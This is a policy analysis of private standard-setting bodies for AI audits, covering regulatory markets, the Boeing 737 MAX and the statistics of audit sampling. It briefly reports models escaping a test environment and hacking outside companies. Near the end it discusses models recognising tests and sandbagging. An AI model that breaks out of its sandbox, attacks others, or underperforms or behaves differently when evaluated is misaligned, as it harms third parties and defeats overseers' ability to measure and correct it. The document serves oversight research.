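# Private standard-setting bodies for AI audits and evaluations: when they can be given authority

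## Who writes the standards, who audits and who supervises

A private standard-setting body is an organization outside government that writes rules for others to follow. Such bodies write the accounting rules for American listed companies, the safety tests for toys and thousands of other technical standards, and governments often give those rules legal force. Governments and AI companies now want similar private bodies to write the standards for outside checks on AI systems, carry out those checks and, in some proposals, discipline the companies that build the systems ("developers") if they fail the checks.

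Demand for independent AI audits grew quickly in 2026. On September 29 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether each company's safety controls work (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the six agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Meanwhile, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on standards for "independent verification organizations", private AI auditors that the state designates, and another that creates a registry of AI auditors.

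The White House accord does not define a qualified assessor, set a test of independence or include a rule on conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter entry rules, but she is right about the omissions. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with checks of very different rigor.

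### Five roles

Checking a company from outside involves five jobs, which public discussion of AI audits tends not to distinguish: writing the standard, accrediting the auditor, carrying out the audit or evaluation, paying for it, and supervising the whole arrangement. Accreditation is a formal finding that the auditor is competent and impartial. The supervisor has the power to overrule those doing the other four jobs.

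In American company accounting, separate bodies write the standards, do the audits and supervise the auditors. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which the accounting industry founded in 1973, writes the accounting rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, requires listed companies to follow them, as ForHumanity recounts in *Infrastructure of Trust for AI*. State boards license individual accountants. An accounting firm audits each company, and the company pays for the audit. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation established by a 2002 act of Congress, registers the audit firms, inspects their work and disciplines them.

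A working system needs standards for the organization being audited and standards for the auditor. In financial reporting, FASB's rules specify what a company's accounts must contain, and the PCAOB's auditing standards specify how the auditor must examine them. Two international standards form the same pair for AI. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organization manages its AI, and ISO/IEC 42006 covers the competence of those who audit that management.

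Choosing the auditor is separate from paying for the audit. Under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work outside ordinary financial audits, the "engaging party" commissions the work. BABL AI, an AI audit firm, explains in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that this party may be a regulator, the company being assessed or somebody else. So a regulator could choose the auditor and still have the company pay. Most AI assessment today follows the developer-pays model, in which the assessed company chooses and pays its evaluator.

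An accreditor examines the auditor, while a public supervisor, the government body at the top of the system, can also examine the organization that wrote the standard and reject the standard.

### One model release, checked four ways

Suppose a developer called Calder is about to release a model called Heron. Calder's published safety policy promises that the company will test every new model for hacking skill before release, and that a board committee must approve any release where the score passes a stated level.

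An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Calder gives an outside group access to its model Heron for three weeks. The group sets the model a hundred exercises in breaking into practice networks and reports that Heron completed 31, against 12 for the previous model. It might also test a tendency, such as whether Heron hides its own mistakes. Both kinds of test produce a measurement, and somebody has to set a threshold before a result such as 31 counts as a pass or a fail.

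An AI audit checks a claim Calder has made or a requirement it must meet, and ends in a signed conclusion. The auditor reads the test logs, compares dates, interviews staff and concludes that Calder ran the hacking tests on time but that the board committee gave its approval two days after the launch. Calder therefore broke its own policy in one respect, regardless of what Heron can do.

ISO's *Conformity assessment* defines certification as "the provision by an independent body of written assurance" that something meets specific requirements. Calder hires a certification firm, which examines how the company assigns responsibility for AI risks and issues a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate, which Calder posts on its website, covers the company's management system, so Heron could change completely without affecting the certificate.

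A national accreditation body checks that the certification firm does its job properly. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, writes standards but does not certify or accredit. Its *How to verify an accredited certification* directs anyone who doubts a certificate to a global database of accredited ones.

These checks can give different results. Heron may be alarmingly good at breaking into networks even though the auditor finds every promise kept and the certificate is sound. Or Calder may keep terrible records about a harmless model. A customer who reads "certified" as "safe" is making a mistake that auditors know well from finance, where the public takes a clean audit as proof that there was no fraud, though the auditor promised much less. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long proposal for audits of the most advanced developers, calls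 this the "expectations gap" and warns that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models.

In practice the categories overlap. If Calder claims that Heron cannot plan an attack on a hospital network, an auditor cannot sign off on that claim without an evaluator's test results. Brundage and colleagues include this overlap in their definitions, under which evaluation covers any measurement of a model or of the organization behind it, and a full audit combines such measurement with the checking of claims. Using the terms loosely causes more trouble. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the six companies promised to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Monitoring is continuous work with no obvious end, whereas an audit has a stated question and a signed answer,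 so a company could keep that promise without anyone signing a conclusion.

### How much authority a standard can have

A standard gains authority only when a customer, regulator or legislature imposes consequences for ignoring it. These range from almost nothing to exclusion from the market.

| Degree of authority | What a company or person risks by ignoring the standard | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
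| Voluntary advice | Some customers' trust | Manufacturers can pay Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing organization, to certify products that wary buyers might otherwise avoid. |
| Contract term | The contract | Shops that accept payment cards agree by contract to follow the card industry's own data-security standard. |
| Standard cited in a law | A legal penalty | The SEC requires listed companies to follow FASB's accounting rules. |
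| License to practice | The right to do the work | American states license accountants only after they pass an examination that a private professional body writes. |
| Condition of sale | The market | Toys for young children generally need a laboratory test against the standard of ASTM International, a private body, before sale in the United States. |

The same standard can have more authority in some places than in others. ISO notes that certification is a way for most firms to add credibility, but a legal or contractual requirement in some industries. California may be about to give its AI standards more authority. The senator who introduced SB 813, the law on independent verification organizations, described the standards under it as voluntary. Two months after signing it, Governor Newsom published recommendations that the state should set baseline standards "that all AI companies must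 follow" and require independent testing, as quoted in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

How much authority a standard carries can also be unclear, by design or by accident. While SB 813 was before the legislature, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody could tell whether the new standards would be advice, unofficial regulatory benchmarks or preconditions for complying with other laws. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) records this objection in its analysis of the bill, which in its July version ruled out only liability for failing to meet a standard. The Chamber raised a good question, although it opposed the bill unless amended and business groups rarely welcome new standards. Courts, insurers and large customers can all treat "voluntary" guidance as the least a careful company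 would do, and then a document that skipped the safeguards of public rulemaking works much like a regulation. The committee took the concern seriously and suggested putting the standards through the state's ordinary rulemaking procedure.

Most AI standards are still voluntary advice, the weakest of the five degrees. President Trump called the White House accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Contracts may come next. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, told interviewers at the launch of his nonprofit, AVERI, that he expects large business customers and insurers to make audits a condition of doing business. The EU's AI Act provides for the strongest degree, condition of sale. It requires an outside assessment before some high-risk systems,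 such as certain biometric tools, can enter the market, though the EU has postponed those rules to December 2027.

### Who fills the roles for AI

Standards organizations, industry groups and governments are all writing standards. ISO and its sister body IEC supply the general management standards. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, has issued early best practices, and the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, has set minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. The AI Underwriting Company has a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, which the American accountants' institute now pairs with its own established report on service companies' controls. On the government side, California has a new state commission. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, which would operate without government oversight, according to The Information's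 *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The White House accord also leaves each developer to set minimum internal standards for its own controls.

Two professions with different skills compete to do the checking. One is specialist evaluators, who know how models behave. OpenAI signed agreements with four of them in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could work covertly against their developer and assess whether existing safeguards would catch it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its job closer to consulting than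 to auditing. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models before release, so governments act as evaluators as well as supervisors.

Accounting and certification firms bring the other set of skills: gathering evidence, testing internal controls and writing an opinion that third parties can rely on. Accountancy Age's *UK moves to regulate AI audit 'wild west' with first global standard* (2025) reports that members of the Big Four accounting networks were launching AI audit services by mid-2025. The British Standards Institution (BSI) sells both tests and certificates. Its scheme for chatbots and similar applications gives the customer measured results and suggestions for improvement, while its scheme for AI risk management ends in a certificate, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. Desai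 argues that neither background qualifies a firm to judge every part of an AI system. That seems right, since running hacking tests and reviewing board minutes call for different people.

BSI also has more than one role. It convened British experts to help develop ISO/IEC 42006, the rules for firms that audit AI management systems, and it is one of those firms. This is common in standards work, because the people who know a subject usually earn their living from it. The overlap is not evidence of bias, but it means someone else has to check the rules.

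Accreditation is patchy. National bodies accredit firms that certify management systems, but Brundage and colleagues were still proposing an accreditation program for auditors of frontier developers in January 2026. ICAEW, the English accountants' institute, reports in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* that the British government has considered certifying AI assurance professionals and has suggested that a regulated professional body might be premature.

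Developers pay for most outside assessment, and donors pay for some of the surrounding work. AVERI, which promotes audits, has taken money from the AI Underwriting Company and from employees of leading AI developers.

Supervision is the least filled of the five roles. The White House task force agreed dates with the six companies, but the pledges remain voluntary. EU states appoint notified bodies, the private certifiers that assess products under EU law, and BSI is still waiting for that status under the AI Act. Brundage and colleagues want private organizations to carry out audits and a public body to oversee them, as an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. Several contributors to their paper work for organizations that do this kind of assessment, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so their preference for private auditors should carry somewhat less weight. Their proposal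 that the public body could strip auditors of accreditation is more persuasive because it would constrain those same organizations.

### Five conditions for trusting a private body

A private body has a good claim to authority over AI audits and evaluations when five conditions hold:

1. Its standards are exact enough that two competent auditors with the same evidence would reach the same conclusion.
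2. The auditor does not depend on the goodwill of the developer that pays for the work.
3. The auditor can see the models, records and staff that the question requires, and can publish unwelcome findings.
4. Developers and auditors that break the rules face sanctions that cost them more than compliance would.
5. A public supervisor has the expertise and the legal power to inspect the private body, overrule it and, if necessary, replace it.

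## The case for delegating standards to a private body

A government could write and enforce AI rules itself, so anyone who wants a private body to do it needs a reason. Supporters of delegation usually give five:

1. Government lacks the expertise to write good rules for AI.
2. Private bodies can revise their rules faster than legislatures and agencies can.
3. The industry bears the cost.
4. Private bodies that compete with one another have a reason to improve.
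5. Government can still judge the results, even where it could not have devised the methods.

Without the claim about results, the other four would amount to a case for giving up public control altogether.

### How a regulatory market would work

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) contains the fullest version of the argument. A law journal published an updated version in 2026. Gillian Hadfield is a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works for Anthropic, a company the scheme would regulate.

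The case for delegation rests partly on a "technical deficit" in current policy, meaning a lack of detailed rules. Canada's toy rules limit how fast a flame may travel along the fabric of a plush toy held at 45 degrees, but no comparable rule defines a "fair" or "robust" AI system. Governments hope that standards organizations will supply the detail, but under ISO/IEC 42001 each company sets its own objectives and is then checked on whether it pursues them.

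The "democratic deficit" concerns who makes the choices. Engineers could write safety rules for steam boilers without much public debate, because everyone wanted to prevent explosions. How much bias or risk to accept from an AI system is a political question, but most members of ISO's technical committees work for companies that will use the standards. ISO also sells its standards, and Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen of them. So the best-developed case for private authority over AI is also a case against giving that authority to an ordinary standard-setting body.

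Their alternative is a market of licensed "private regulators", firms or nonprofits that write requirements for AI companies and check compliance. They illustrate it with the risk that somebody uses a model to make biological weapons:

1. The government sets the outcome. Here it might ask for high confidence that attackers using the best available methods cannot get the model to help them produce listed toxins.
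2. It sets a date by which every developer of the most advanced models must hire a licensed private regulator.
3. Firms that specialize in attacking models to find their weaknesses ("red teaming") apply for licenses, and a government-appointed expert group judges their methods.
4. Each developer picks a licensed firm and pays it. The contract, backed by government authorization, lets the firm impose requirements and collect fines.
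5. The expert group keeps checking the firms' results and can suspend, restrict or revoke a license.

This scheme differs from self-regulation because the government controls the outcome, a distinction the earlier paper *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) also drew.

Fathom, a nonprofit led by Andrew Freedman that sponsored California's SB 813, promotes a gentler version. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which government sets outcomes and licenses competing independent verification organizations (IVOs), and developers choose whether to take part. Developers that pass earn a mark of trust and some legal protection. An IVO cannot issue fines, and its main sanction is to refuse certification, which may lose it the client. Fathom has since accepted that participation should be compulsory for catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or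 loss of control over a model.

### Who has the expertise

Fathom argues that AI is too complex for most government regulators. Hadfield and Clark agree, and add that even well-paid public engineers would have little incentive to take the risks needed to develop new testing technology.

China is an awkward case for this view, and Hadfield and Clark describe it themselves. Chinese regulators issued rules for generative AI in 2023, and by 2024 a national standards committee had turned them into numerical tests. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. A state can evidently write exact rules quickly when it wants to. Hadfield and Clark reply that nobody knows how the tests affect the quality and cost of the models, and that Chinese officials can see inside companies in a way Western governments cannot. It is also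 much easier to write a test that counts refusals than one that measures whether a model could help design a pathogen.

Private verifiers are short of expertise too. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) accept that most knowledge of frontier AI safety sits inside the developers. They expect a guaranteed market to draw that knowledge out, and they name METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and the large audit firms as places where much of it already exists. Business groups that opposed an earlier California auditing bill called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They had an interest in saying so, but if a law required audits next month, there would certainly be too few auditors.

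The dispute is therefore about who can best hire people away from developers. Private firms have an advantage because they can pay more than agencies, but governments can recruit these people too, as the British and American testing institutes have shown. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the seven-member commission in SB 813 could never master every field that uses AI, whereas standards organizations convene thousands of specialists. This is an argument against a small commission more than against government. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested addressing the problem with extra staff or expert working groups.

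### Speed and cost

A testing firm acting alone can change its methods within days of learning about a new kind of attack, while a legislature may need years. Standards organizations don't move as fast as such a firm. In praising them, the Chamber described experts working "over many years" toward consensus, which is hardly faster than ordinary rulemaking.

Licensing could also slow a private firm down. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would license IVOs for the largest developers. Each applicant would have to submit a plan of its tests and methods, and a Commerce Department official would have to find every element adequate. An IVO could lose its license for departing seriously from the plan or for using methods that new technology has made obsolete. The bill tries to reconcile these two requirements by making applicants explain how they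 will keep their methods current. How well that works will depend on whether the department reviews each change or only the procedure for making changes.

Hadfield and Clark argue that a regulatory market could also work faster across borders. Governments began trying to harmonize their rules for medical devices in 1992 and still had no common regime twenty years later. A regulatory market doesn't need such an agreement. Suppose seven firms check facial-recognition systems: three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the results and one uses panels of citizens. Each country keeps its own goals and licenses the firms whose methods it trusts, so a company may need checks from only one or two firms to sell everywhere it wants to.

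The cost argument is weaker. Fees from developers would pay for the testing, but Hadfield and Clark say that public oversight of the private regulators would still need "robust funding". A government can also charge industry for public regulation, as the US Food and Drug Administration does when it collects fees from drug companies to review their products. Delegation does change the developer's position as a customer, because a company can replace a private verifier but not an agency.

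### What competing verifiers compete on

Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, built his objection on that difference in July 2026. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, he argues that IVOs competing for clients will provide the minimum that government demands and focus on being quick and cheap. He cites the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash, which lost business to more compliant rivals if they refused a bank the top grade. Customers may not correct the problem either. The buyer of a building wants strict fire codes, but some buyers of AI may welcome light verification as a sign that the developer is concentrating on features, because much of the harm from a failure would fall on other people.

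Hadfield and Clark would accept part of this. In their design, private regulators compete on cost and efficiency but deliberately not on quality, because the license is supposed to keep quality at the level the government chose. Whether Scholl is right then depends on how well the government can define and enforce that level. A cheap verifier can be a good one if the requirement is exact and easy to check, but if it is vague, clients will choose the verifier that interprets it most generously.

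Assigning verifiers to developers at random would stop developers from shopping around. Scholl points out that it would also remove verifiers' reward for developing better methods, which was the reason for having a market. A supervisor could restore some of that reward by giving more work to verifiers whose past findings held up, but it would then have to judge the quality of their work. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* instead proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that the insurer loses its own money if it misjudges the risk.

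Frontier AI also has few customers for verification. Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three developers cannot support a competitive market of private regulators. Even if three verifiers equally shared the six companies that signed the White House accord, each would have only two clients, and losing one would cost it half its income from this work. Hadfield and Clark want developers to be able to switch verifiers easily, which keeps prices down but makes the threat to leave more credible. Fathom concedes that a competitive marketplace fits voluntary certification better than compulsory checks for catastrophic risk, the kind of risk that most worries the scheme's supporters.

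### Judging results when the disaster is rare

Hadfield and Clark's clearest examples involve frequent events. Self-driving cars make many trips and have many minor accidents, so a government could compare the accident rates of different private regulators' clients and act on the differences.

Catastrophes are too rare to supply that kind of data. The FRONTIER Act concerns incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Suppose a government would tolerate a 1% chance of such an incident per model per year, and a verifier's clients have run ten models for a year without one. At the 95% confidence level, that record is compatible with a yearly risk as high as 26% per model. The verifier would need about 300 model-years without an incident to show that the risk was below 1%, and by then the models would be very different.

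The bill instead counts mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits "outweigh" its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. Two competent assessors could differ by a factor of a hundred on the probability of a disaster and reach opposite conclusions. An IVO loses its license if models it verified fall short, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This is a sensible incentive for verifiers, but it depends on someone in government noticing the shortfall.

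Supporters can reply that safety regulators rarely wait for disasters before judging whether something is safe. Aviation engineers approve a wing based on calculations and load tests, and Hadfield and Clark's expert group would judge verifiers similarly, by the quality of their attacks on a model. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument. The government would now be judging methods, which requires the expertise that the case for delegation assumes it lacks.

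A government that relies on reported outcomes can miss even actual harm. In July 2026 Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. Freedman and Hadfield recount that Anthropic found its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, and that nobody had detected it at the time.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

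American aircraft certification relies partly on expertise outside the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees make some safety findings on its behalf, because it cannot employ enough engineers to check every part of an airliner. From 2009, Boeing had a broader authorization that let it select and manage these employees itself. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

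The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key FAA certification engineers had not known about the change. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

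According to Levin (2020), *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, the House investigation found sweeping engineering failures and deception at Boeing and significant errors in government oversight. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), but the facts about information that never reached the FAA are not partisan. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to the kind of fault involved in the crashes within four seconds. Boeing knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator but did not tell the FAA or its customers, and no rule required it to. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA also failed to pass on what they knew. One raised concerns inside the company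 in 2016 but never relayed them to the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler.

The committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's technical experts after Boeing objected. Having experts on staff does not help an agency much if its managers won't back them.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but strengthened the FAA's supervision. The FAA must now approve the individuals who do delegated work and assign its own advisers to them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and managers who interfere with delegated staff face civil penalties. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react. The act also authorized money for the FAA to hire engineers and software specialists. These changes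 helped only in part. An expert panel required by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's managers still had ways to retaliate against delegated staff, for example through pay.

The comparison with AI is limited because Boeing's delegated staff worked for the company they were checking, whereas an IVO would be a separate organization. Freedman and Hadfield use Boeing as an example of a company that does not get to decide alone whether its aircraft is fit to fly. That is the law, but on the MAX the FAA left much of the decision to Boeing employees. An IVO would remove the pressure from an employer, but it would not help a supervisor that could not tell when the IVO had missed something or when the developer had withheld something from the IVO.

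The case for delegation therefore needs a sixth premise, that the state keeps enough expertise of its own to notice failure. Supporters tend to omit it, but Hadfield and Clark acknowledge it. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning about underfunded oversight and say governments would still need in-house technical staff. They hope the burden would shrink, because a government would supervise perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand AI companies. That saving may be real for AI in hiring or banking, but it disappears for frontier models, where there are about as many developers as there would be verifiers. The supervisor would also have to rerun some of the verifiers' tests and examine some models directly, and engineers who can do that could have tested the models in the first place.

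### A public agency instead

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a different design, modeled on the FAA. Developers of models above a computing-power threshold would have to submit them to a qualified third party for testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release that posed unacceptable risks.

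Amodei's proposal leaves more room for private verifiers than the model it is based on suggests. He would accept as the tester either a government agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects, and he calls the second option "regulatory markets". He would not delegate the decision to stop a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, by contrast, has proposed an industry-funded body whose tests models would eventually have to pass.

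Government power over releases also carries risks, and Anthropic ran into one that same month. TechCentral reports that the US commerce secretary placed two new Anthropic models under export controls days after their launch, because researchers at Amazon had bypassed a safeguard. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was, but it had to disable both models worldwide, and restoring them took two weeks of negotiation with no set procedure. Amodei wants the blocking power limited to his four risks and protected against political favoritism. A published test applied by a separate body would help with that, which may be a better argument for private verifiers than their speed or lower cost. But the test would not bind a government that could still impose export controls.

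Politics may rule out a public AI regulator in the United States, whatever its merits. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, said that "there will not be an FDA for AI". If that holds, policymakers will be choosing between private verifiers and very little oversight. But private verifiers also need a capable public supervisor, which the same administration would have to fund.

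## Standards exact enough to audit against

Auditors can check a claim only against something definite. Accountants call this the need for "suitable criteria". They have rules about it because they check many things besides company accounts, such as the floor area of a building or a firm's compliance with a law. The PCAOB's *AT Section 101* contains one set of American rules for this work, under which criteria must have four attributes:

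- Objectivity: the criteria are free from bias.
- Measurability: they allow reasonably consistent measurements, in numbers or in words.
- Completeness: they leave out nothing that would change the conclusion.
- Relevance: they bear on the thing the auditor is checking.

Measurability is the hardest of these for AI. Competent people applying the same criterion should ordinarily get materially similar results. If the criteria are too subjective or vague for that, accountants should refuse the job, even if it is only a "review", which gives less assurance than a full examination. Likewise, a shorter AI audit gives a less certain answer but doesn't make a vague question clearer.

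The PCAOB rules also give standard-setting bodies a kind of authority. If a group of experts follows due process, including public comment, accountants can ordinarily treat its criteria as suitable. Companies and industry associations may write criteria, but accountants have to test those against the four attributes.

Criteria can pass this test and still be easy to meet. One company might measure customer satisfaction by whether it resolved every complaint, and another by the number of repeat purchases within three months. An accountant could check a company against either measure, and the company or whoever hires the accountant chooses which one to use. Readers therefore need to see the criteria as well as the accountant's conclusion.

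### Three claims a developer might make

Calder, the imaginary developer of the model Heron, might ask an auditor to confirm that the company followed its published safety framework, that Heron cannot materially help anyone build a biological weapon, or that Heron is aligned.

The claim about the framework is the easiest to audit if the framework is exact. Dated logs are enough to show whether Calder ran its hacking tests before release. A promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards is much harder to check, because two auditors could reasonably disagree about what is appropriate.

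The framework may also be incomplete, since Calder wrote it itself. If it covers only public releases, Calder could comply fully while its own engineers use a riskier model that nobody has tested. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for cases where an audit is right about the item it examined but misleading about the company. Developers typically run many systems, including research models, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product.

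The claim about biological weapons is more relevant to public safety, but nobody can measure it as it stands. An evaluator would have to decide whether the user is a student or a trained virologist, which stage of the work to test, how much help counts as "material", and whether Heron's safeguards are switched on. The evaluator also needs a comparison. A "human uplift study" compares the performance of people who use the model with that of people who have only existing tools, such as internet search.

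After making those choices, an auditor could confirm that biology graduates with Heron scored no more than 10% higher on a particular planning test than graduates with a search engine. Two competent teams could probably agree on the result. But this measurable claim does not cover experts, teams that work for months, or any stage of the work the test left out. The word "cannot" is also gone, because a test can show only that certain people, using certain methods, did not get the help they wanted.

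"Aligned" roughly means that a model pursues the goals its developers and users intend, but there is no agreed measure of it. Competent evaluators could differ on whose intentions count, which situations matter and how many lapses are too many, so accountants who followed the PCAOB's rule would have to decline to audit a claim that a model is aligned. They could audit narrower claims that would not establish alignment, for example that Calder ran every deception test listed in its policy and published all the results, or that Heron hid a mistake in 3 of 200 simulated office tasks.

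Legislators have trouble writing exact criteria as well. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July version of California's SB 813 called for standards on whether a system's level of risk was "appropriate" given its purpose, its users and the possible harm. These factors are relevant, but an auditor would still have to decide what level was appropriate.

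### The audit risk formula

Even with exact criteria, an auditor can reach the wrong conclusion. In the PCAOB's *AS 1101*, "audit risk" is the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter. It has three components:

- Inherent risk is how prone a statement is to material error before anyone considers the company's controls.
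- Control risk is the risk that the company's controls will not prevent or catch the error in time.
- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's own tests will miss it.

The PCAOB describes audit risk as a "function" of these components and gives no equation. Accounting textbooks usually multiply them, as AccountingTools' *Audit risk model definition* does:

Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

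Suppose an auditor wants audit risk to be no more than 5%. The auditor judges that inherent risk is 0.8, because the item is complicated and errors are common, and that control risk is 0.5, because the company's checks catch about half of the errors. Detection risk must then be:

0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125

The auditor's tests may therefore miss at most one error in eight. If the company's controls were useless, control risk would be 1 and the tests could miss at most one in sixteen.

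With a 5% audit risk, more than 5% of clean opinions can be wrong. Suppose errors arise in 800 of 1,000 items like this one, and the company catches 400 of them. The auditor misses 50 of the remaining 400 errors, which is 5% of the 1,000 items. If the auditor raises no false alarms, 650 items get a clean opinion (the 600 sound ones and the 50 with missed errors), so about 8% of the clean opinions are wrong.

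These numbers are matters of judgment even in accounting, but auditors there have seen a great many similar accounts. For frontier models, nobody has a sound basis for any of the three:

- **Inherent risk.** The auditor would need to know how often a new model has a dangerous ability or tendency before the developer adds safeguards. There are only a few frontier developers, and each new model differs from the ones before it.
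- **Control risk.** This depends on how often safeguards fail in real use. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments concentrate on models and comparatively rarely cover safeguards or a company's safety culture.
- **Detection risk.** Evaluators would need to know how often their tests miss a problem that is really there. They could practice on models with deliberately planted flaws, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose in training.

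Suppose an auditor somehow knew that the first two numbers were 0.8 and 0.5, but knew only that detection risk was between 0.1 and 0.9. Audit risk would then be between 4% and 36%, too wide a range to support a 5% target.

When inherent risk is high, an accountant does more testing to reduce detection risk. But a more capable AI model may be both more dangerous and better at hiding what it can do, so detection risk could rise when the auditor needs to reduce it.

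### What 300 clean tests can show

Auditors rarely examine everything. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to fewer than all the items in a group to judge some characteristic of the group. Tests of an AI model also cover only a sample of its enormous number of possible uses.

Suppose an evaluator sends Heron 300 independent requests that it should refuse, and it refuses every one. If Heron's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests without a failure, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 such tests.

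The calculation assumes the tests are independent. If the evaluator wrote ten requests and reworded each one thirty times, the 300 tests might carry little more information than ten.

The result also applies only to the kind of case the evaluator sampled. Three hundred short requests in English show little about long conversations, other languages or a version of Heron that can run programs. Brundage and colleagues point out that behavior can also change while the model stays the same, because developers change filters, instructions, connected tools and the rules that route requests between models. They call this "configuration drift". Results from last month's configuration may not apply to the product customers use now.

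A 1% failure rate may be tolerable for an assistant that books meetings. It is much worse against a determined attacker, who chooses requests deliberately and can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts would give the attacker a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

A sample of a model's behavior is least useful if the model can tell that it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognized an emissions test and cut pollution during it, so more runs of the same test would not have exposed the problem. Frontier models have also shown signs of recognizing tests, which can happen without any engineer intending it. A model might behave better than usual during a test, or it might "sandbag", which means deliberately underperforming to look less capable than it is. In either case the evaluator doesn't learn how the model behaves with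 customers.

Evaluators can make tests more realistic, compare test behavior with records of real use, or look inside the model for signs of hidden ability. Brundage and colleagues propose addressing sandbagging in an audit that lasts months and includes some access to the model's internals. An evaluator with a few weeks and ordinary access would struggle to rule out sandbagging.

### Are evaluations mature enough to standardize?

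Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside assessment of AI systems in December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and developers often did not renew the results after changing a system. Some benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) had poor questions or had leaked into training data, and others did not measure what they were supposed to. Red-teaming results depended on the attackers' skill. Developers and evaluators usually did not publish a detailed account of the threats they were testing for.

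Developers' reports often gave too little detail for an outsider to repeat the evaluations. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a modified version of a public biology benchmark that replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but readers could not compare the score with published ones unless they knew exactly what had changed. Some reports gave results only for models with safeguards switched on, which reveals little about what an attacker could do after bypassing them. Others claimed performance above the "human average" without saying which humans they meant.

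Readers of an audit need to see the criteria, but developers can make published test questions useless by training their models on them, a problem that accountants rarely face. A standard-setting body can get around this by publishing the subject, scoring rules and pass mark while keeping most of the questions secret. It would then have to replace the questions regularly and have someone independent confirm that each new set was as hard as the last.

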